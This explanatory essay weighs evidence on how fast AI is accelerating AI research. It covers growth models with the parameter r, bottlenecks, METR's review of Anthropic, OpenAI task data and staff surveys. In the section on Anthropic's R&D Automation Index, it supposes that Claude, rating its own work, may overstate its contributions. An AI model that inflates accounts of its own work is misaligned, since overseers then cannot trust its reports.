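Their toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two copies on the same hardware. Each later doubling takes more papers because improvements get harder to find. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, two copies need 3 months for the first and four copies need 4.5 months for the second, so progress slows down. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they need 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up.

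Eth and Davidson express the difference with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To double software once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. If software that is twice as good also supplies twice as much research effort, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

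times as long as the one before.

| r | New effort needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. At r = 1.2, if the first doubling takes a month, all later doublings together take only about eight more months, so the formula predicts infinitely good software within a year. Real software has physical limits, so r would eventually have to fall. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think those limits are only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can do all the research.

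Progress can also be very fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that handing research over to AI shortens the doubling time from about six months to one month. At r = 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in the following ten months, though each doubling would take longer than the last. The handover gives a one-time jump in speed, and r determines only whether progress then speeds up or slows down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a "reproduction number", which is above 1 when improvements amplify one another from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be rapid while this number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

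Nobody can yet measure r for AI researchers, so the estimates come from human ones. They compare how fast software improved in a field with how fast research effort grew. Most of the figures that Eth and Davidson report come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
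| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider the estimate for image recognition, which ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, the most relevant of Epoch's published figures. They raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power was growing when people made these improvements, and in their scenario it wouldn't be. Progress could slow down or accelerate within this range, since each doubling would take twice as long as the last at r = 0.5 and about 30 per cent less time at r = 2.

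The data behind these estimates are also weak. Epoch measured research effort in image recognition by counting researchers, without adjusting for ability. The figure for algorithms in general divides 28 per cent yearly improvement by 7 per cent yearly growth in effort, and Eth and Davidson inferred the growth in effort from American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) likewise finds that estimates fall on both sides of 1, and warns that the measures of effort and progress are very imperfect. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) objects that formal models can hide guesswork, since some of that paper's inputs were guesses by five AI company employees.

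These estimates also provide little evidence about work without a score. Most of them measure progress by the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so they cover only progress that somebody could score. They count the effort of human researchers, who also chose what to work on, so applying the same r to AI systems assumes the systems would choose as well as people did.

### When some of the work doesn't speed up

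If AI speeds up only part of the research, the remaining work limits the overall speedup. Suppose that 70 per cent of research time goes to work with a score and 30 per cent to work without one, and that AI makes the scored work ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 37, with 7 days of scored work and 30 days of unscored work, so research as a whole goes 2.7 times faster. Even if the scored work took no time, the project would still take 30 days, so research could go at most 3.3 times faster.

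After the tenfold speed-up, unscored work takes up 81 per cent of the project's time. Making the scored work ten times faster again would shorten the project from 37 days to 30.7, a much smaller gain than the first.

This makes acceleration harder to achieve. Let θ be the share of time that goes to scored work, and suppose that AI does this work faster in proportion to the quality of its software. A 1 per cent improvement in software then speeds up research by only θ per cent, and each doubling takes roughly 2^(1/r − θ) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if

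r × θ > 1

At first θ is 0.7, so r has to be above 1.43, slightly more than the central estimate for image recognition. After the tenfold speed-up θ is 0.19, so r has to be above 5.3, more than any estimate in the table. A loop could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. In their model, AI improves one set of algorithms but not another that the system also needs. They expect AI to help more with improvements that are easy to verify, such as running a model more efficiently, than with designing new model architectures. A growth spurt can also end because the algorithms that AI can improve reach their own limit. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

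The figure of 2.7 assumes that every project needs 30 days of unscored work, however cheap the other work becomes. But researchers might be able to change the mix, for instance by testing ten ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one to test. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a parameter, ρ. If scored work becomes x times faster, the speed-up in the example is

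(0.7x^ρ + 0.3)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is −1, the formula gives the same result as the fixed mix. Higher values of ρ mean that scored work can replace unscored work more easily. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes x^0.7.

| ρ | Speed-up if scored work is 10 times faster | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 11 |
| −0.2 | 4.5 | about 410 |
| 0 | 5.0 | no limit |

When scored work improves tenfold, the speed-ups differ by less than a factor of two, but the largest possible speed-ups differ far more. Measurements of how much AI currently speeds up research may therefore be little help in predicting where the bottleneck will eventually stop further gains.

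### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also try to calculate whether existing feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In their main model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of the loop depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The condition is

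return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Algorithms are more efficient when training a model to a given level takes less computing power. Research effort combines researchers and computing power, weighted by what companies spend on each.

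Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Data from past models suggest that doubling training compute raises the score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises it by the same amount. They define capability as the exponential of the score, so the last term has an elasticity of 6.5.

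There is almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

To compare this with experience, they use the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Evidence from the start of that period didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

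The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge, and faster engineering doesn't speed up all of research equally. Both problems suggest that the true value is below 9 per cent. But the 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate, which includes every part of development, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculate from the survey.

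Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. The 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, so the newest models could have a larger effect.

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calculation "very loose" and say that it is meant as a first draft. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

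Self-sustaining acceleration might also be limited to some kinds of work. Another of the paper's models separates narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that progress would accelerate on tasks that are easy to verify, including much of mathematics and coding, while other work lagged behind. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms would have to keep improving them at a similar rate. That could happen if, for example, an AI system trying to raise benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from far less data.

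AI companies can also use the money they earn from better models to buy more computing power, which helps them build even better models. This feedback could speed up progress even if people kept doing all the work that requires judgement. Cunningham and colleagues model it separately but leave it out of their calculation, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

### Computing power for experiments

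Even researchers with excellent judgement need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If AI greatly increased the number of researchers but not the number of chips, each researcher would have less compute for experiments.

Davidson examines this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using the same kind of formula as above, with research labour and computing power as the two inputs. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. That limit is still high, since a year's progress would take only about 12 days.

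The limit depends heavily on ρ, and Davidson quotes an Epoch post saying that there is no good estimate of it. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed enormously without stopping progress, which is some evidence against a severe bottleneck. This evidence is weaker if the scarce input is experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, because a company can run only a few of those at a time.

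Eth and Davidson give several reasons why fixed hardware might not stop progress. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear. They could also work on prompting or the software around a model, which needs little computing power. Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

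But some improvements may show their value only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that algorithmic efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest ones. If progress depends on large models, many small experiments can't fully replace large ones, and better algorithms may stop helping once training compute stops growing. Alternatively, Cunningham and colleagues suggest, researchers may have looked for methods that work in large models because they expected to have more computing power. With fixed hardware, they might have found different methods.

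The time it takes to train a new model could also slow the loop, even with plenty of chips. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could make a training run three times shorter and still provide ten times as much effective computing power.

An experiment could measure how far researchers can replace computing power by randomly varying how much of each a team gets. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the two are poor substitutes.

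### Is research judgement a lasting bottleneck?

Scarce computing power makes good judgement more valuable, because a researcher who picks better ideas needs fewer experiments. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the need for this judgement will keep AI progress closer to linear than exponential. He accepts that AI is automating engineering and will automate basic research on models. But he thinks agents will remain best at improving one measure at a time, while leading researchers have to combine many ideas and balance many measures. For instance, a model with a lower prediction error isn't necessarily more useful.

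Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. One researcher may benefit a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce similar ideas, as the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project did when people gave them no starting directions.

Most of Lambert's evidence is his own experience of training models. He recalls that during his PhD, researchers had high hopes for automated methods of choosing model designs and settings, but the methods never changed his job. The trial by Kirgis and colleagues supports his view more directly. None of this shows that the limit is permanent, and Lambert expects this period to last "a few years". The limit he considers permanent is that people will decide how companies spend billions of dollars on computing.

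One reply is that AI research may not need much of this judgement. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, assumes that much of the work is software engineering. The best evidence for this view is how much progress comes from measurable improvements. Ball cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that research makes each company's use of computing power about four times more effective every year. That figure doesn't show how much of the gain depended on people choosing the right improvements to pursue, so it is also compatible with Lambert's view.

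Another reply, which Anthropic suggested after its weak-to-strong project, is that cheap experiments can replace judgement. Suppose one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, and one in 50 of an agent's. The agent needs ten times as many experiments to find an idea that works, but it spends no more than the researcher if each experiment costs a tenth as much.

Replacing judgement in this way works much less well when the score is unreliable. Suppose each experiment on a bad idea has a 5 per cent chance of making it look good. For every idea that works, the researcher will get 0.2 false successes on average, while the agent will get about 2.5. Repeating the promising experiments would reduce the agent's false successes to about 0.1 if the errors were random. If the measure itself were wrong, as one reviewer suspected in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the same bad ideas would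 pass again.

AI might also learn to make better research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This is the most direct evidence here that judgement can improve along with other abilities. But Anthropic was evaluating its own model, and doing well on individual decisions doesn't show that a model could choose a research programme whose value takes years to become clear.

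Jang argues in *Underdetermination at the frontier* that evidence may not settle this dispute before the outcome is known. Someone who expects fast progress can treat any obstacle as temporary, while someone who expects a plateau can say that AI has so far automated only the easier work. The tasks AI now does may be "unusually easy to delineate, describe, and assess performance on", according to a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Jang quotes. If so, automating them quickly would only bring researchers to the remaining obstacles sooner.

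The two views lead to different predictions about how researchers will spend their time. If judgement remains a bottleneck while AI speeds up everything else, researchers should spend a growing share of their time choosing questions and interpreting results, as in the 70/30 example. If AI is learning to make these decisions too, researchers should be able to hand over more of them without the research getting worse.

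## What company records, field studies and surveys show

AI companies hold the most detailed records of how much AI speeds up AI research. They publish some of the figures, and in 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers examine many of its unpublished ones.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

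METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has written success criteria, so a program or a judge model can grade it. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the project's staff agreed with the central estimate.

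The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny, other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. This kind of index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how well the compared models do on it, so adding other companies' models can change every score. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 may understate Anthropic's progress.

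The result also relies on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that this jump might be temporary if Mythos Preview was just a larger kind of model. The unreleased models make this less likely because they continue the faster trend. METR is also confident that training compute didn't start growing faster.

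Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The organization METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. It also says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

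### Why the index can't settle the question for unscored work

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because AECI focuses on verifiable tasks. METR is even less sure how the acceleration carries over to broader, less well-specified tasks.

Suppose two companies' models both gain 19 points on such an index in a year. The first company's models also get much better at choosing research questions, while the second's don't improve at this at all. The index wouldn't reflect this difference, because it doesn't include that task. Adding more benchmarks wouldn't help if each new one also needed an automatic score.

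A model's overall score can hide large differences in its performance across scored tasks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better on software benchmarks, and worse on mathematics, than expected from their overall scores. Differences between scored and unscored work could be even larger.

METR's time-horizon chart has a similar limitation. It shows the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person needs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's warning that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for "sensible value judgments". METR also notes that its tasks involve no other agents and that very few penalize a single mistake. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) adds that in real work it may be unclear what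 needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

The index could also underestimate progress, since METR mentions evidence that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The doubling is also indirect evidence about unscored work. Anthropic had to choose experiments and interpret the results to improve its models twice as fast, so this work can't have completely blocked progress.

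But the pace could double without any improvement in judgement. In the previous section's example, 30 per cent of research time went to unscored work. If AI made the other 70 per cent 3.5 times faster, a 100-day project would take 50 days, with 20 spent on scored work and 30 on unscored work. A doubling is therefore consistent with AI learning to supply judgement, but also with judgement being about to become a bottleneck.

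A METR study published two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested judgement more directly. It added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

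Models' failure to design useful evaluations matters because a research loop needs a steady supply of new benchmarks. But when every attempt fails, the test can't show whether models are getting closer to success. To measure that, METR would need a finer scale, such as how much work it would take a researcher to make each design usable, and would have to repeat the test on later models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

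METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before, AI would add 0.8 times the old pace, and progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would add about a quarter of the old pace if progress is 1.3 times as fast, and 1.6 times the old pace if it is three times as fast. The 80 per cent figure is also very uncertain, so the possible range is wider still.

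METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Forecasting AI Futures likewise quotes Anthropic as saying that the advances behind Mythos Preview came without significant help from AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. The argument is reasonable, but ruling out other causes is weaker evidence than an experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure.

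Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". People therefore still supplied much of the judgement in the research that sped up. The speedup is evidence about research that people check, and much weaker evidence about research that AI systems judge themselves.

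Even for well-specified tasks, a doubling isn't the same as compounding. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps:

1. Better models do more of the research work.
2. More research work adds to total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better models.

Davidson's view of the first step changed most, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced much more research labour. On the second step, a doubling without a shortage of computing power counts against the most severe bottleneck theories, but a shortage could still come later. On the third, some of the recent progress may have come from improvements that were unusually easy to find. He concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he only moderately revised his estimate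 of a subsequent intelligence explosion.

This distinction is sensible because AI could take over a task quickly without progress speeding up any further. The figure of 1.9 compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average afterwards. A single step up to a faster but steady pace would give the same result as a loop whose gains kept growing. METR does mention signs that some growth rates have risen again recently. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. To show compounding, Anthropic would have to show that the pace kept rising after accounting for extra staff and computing power, including what it uses for experiments.

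### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez says that Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that it hadn't reached the threshold.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of that August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

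In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depended largely on who was judging.

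Other Anthropic documents give slightly lower figures. According to thezvi, the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.7 from the Haiku 5.5 card, and says METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. These estimates are closely related, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement among three independent studies would.

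Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The index relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which places it near the bottom of the first section's ordering of signals. If Claude overrates the importance of its own contributions, the index will be too high, and switching to a different rating model could change the index even if the work stayed the same.

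The index is also hard to interpret if total work is growing. Suppose people do 100 units of research both before and after Claude arrives, and Claude adds 35 units of routine work that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude then leads 26 per cent of the total, even though people haven't handed anything over. The rise from under 1 per cent is probably too steep to come only from rating errors, but it doesn't show which decisions people have stopped making.

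Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. gentic.news, which summarizes the post, reports that Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of the hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026, a rise of 50 points. However, a task can have an open-ended method and still have a clear goal. For example, an engineer may leave Claude to work out how to fix a problem and still know at once whether the fix worked.

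McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace within weeks. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) listed a TechCrunch headline about Anthropic warning that it was very close to recursive self-improvement. The warning is worth taking seriously, but it can't replace the redacted measurements.

### OpenAI's research tasks

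OpenAI measures something closer to everyday research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update to a September report, estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent that involved launching them, and 25 per cent that involved writing code to run finished models. Code for running models is fairly easy to test and time, so easy checking doesn't guarantee success. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

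People can estimate a task's length only once someone has defined the task, so the table gives little information about whether agents could choose the tasks themselves. OpenAI says people remain a core part of its research.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Lee reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents completed slightly fewer than half of tasks that take a person two to four hours. Naam attributes part of the gap to the fact that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, because a program has to mark the answers. He also argues that the gap is growing. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than in forecasts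 based on METR's chart.

The comparison is rough because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours and the two companies' models differ. OpenAI's staff may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But Naam's main point is convincing, because real tasks depend on other people's work and on knowledge that nobody has written down.

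The rate of progress depends on how reliable an agent has to be. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at a success rate of about a quarter more than doubled in seven months. Naam's figure for slower growth is for a success rate of 80 per cent. An agent that succeeds a third of the time is useful if a program can reject its failed attempts, because it can try again. When nobody can easily tell which attempts failed, an agent has to be right most of the time before people can rely on it, so Naam's stricter measure is the better guide to unscored research.

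### How much faster people think they are

Employees report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. The fourfold gain cited in the previous section was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff about Mythos Preview. The Indian Express reports that by October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

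According to Infobae, METR considers these answers very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, and people gave them little thought. One extreme answer can also distort an average. If nine people say they are three times as productive and one says 93 times, the average is 12.

Even accurate answers wouldn't show how much faster the company was moving overall, because the work that AI didn't speed up would limit the total gain. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from before METR's report, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because progress also depends on other research work, computing power and data.

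Survey results can depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what question Anthropic's staff were answering and how long they spent on it. Someone who produces four times as much code may not finish a project in a quarter of the time. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one.

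METR had its own reason to distrust such answers, because in its 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR has since changed the experiment's design, and its *February 2026 progress report* refers to newer data on how AI accelerates developers. The original result is therefore a poor guide to how much current tools help. It is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up, at work they know well and soon after doing it.

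People may answer more carefully when asked what they would give up. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. A team willing to give up 40 per cent of its headcount expects 60 people with agents to do about as much as 100 without them. If output is proportional to staff, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below 12. The comparison is rough because the two companies and their models differ, and researchers may be reluctant to give up colleagues for other reasons.

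### From more code to more research

Companies can also count what their staff produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if a line of code was worth as much as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents at least doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree.

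In the previous section's formula, if ρ is zero and coding makes up a third of the work, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). But AI may write longer code than people do, or code that matters less. If each line is worth half as much, output rises by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, which suggests that much of the extra code doesn't lead to finished products. If the same relationship between activity (2.8 times as much) and releases (1.3 times as many) held at Anthropic, eight times as much code would mean about 1.7 times as much finished work. This is a very rough calculation, because the 180 per cent is an upper figure and releasing software isn't the same as doing research. Still, it suggests that reviewing code and deciding what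 to finish can limit output when writing code takes much less work.

Discoveries are closer to what people want from research than code or releases are. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. Such records don't rely on researchers' impressions of their own productivity. But they cover fields where people can often confirm a discovery by running a program or checking a proof, so they share some of benchmarks' bias toward results that are easy to check. Counting discoveries also gives minor and major results the same weight unless experts judge the importance of each.

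### What researchers' opinions can show

Experienced researchers can describe work that benchmarks leave out, including which decisions AI now makes well and which ones people still have to make. They see the work every day, so their accounts are useful evidence about current practice. METR's interviews and OpenAI's report both describe AI as helping people who remain central to the research.

Forecasts are less reliable. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Most of the colleagues surveyed before the NeurIPS trial had also underestimated the agents' engineering. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial made the opposite mistake. Because experts err in both directions, a simple adjustment can't correct their forecasts.

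Several experts changed their minds after METR's report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the report as her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner. These changes show that well-informed people found the report persuasive, but they add little independent evidence because any error in METR's estimate would carry over to everyone who relied on it. Anthropic's own staff have seen more of the evidence, but they also have a stake in a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

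Surveys would be more informative if they asked for predictions that could later be checked. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, addresses the possibility that automated research could compress many years of progress into months. Researchers could also predict narrower outcomes, such as how many of an AI system's next 20 proposed projects will produce a result that other teams use. Those predictions would still take months or years to check, and deciding whether a result was worth using would still depend partly on judgement.
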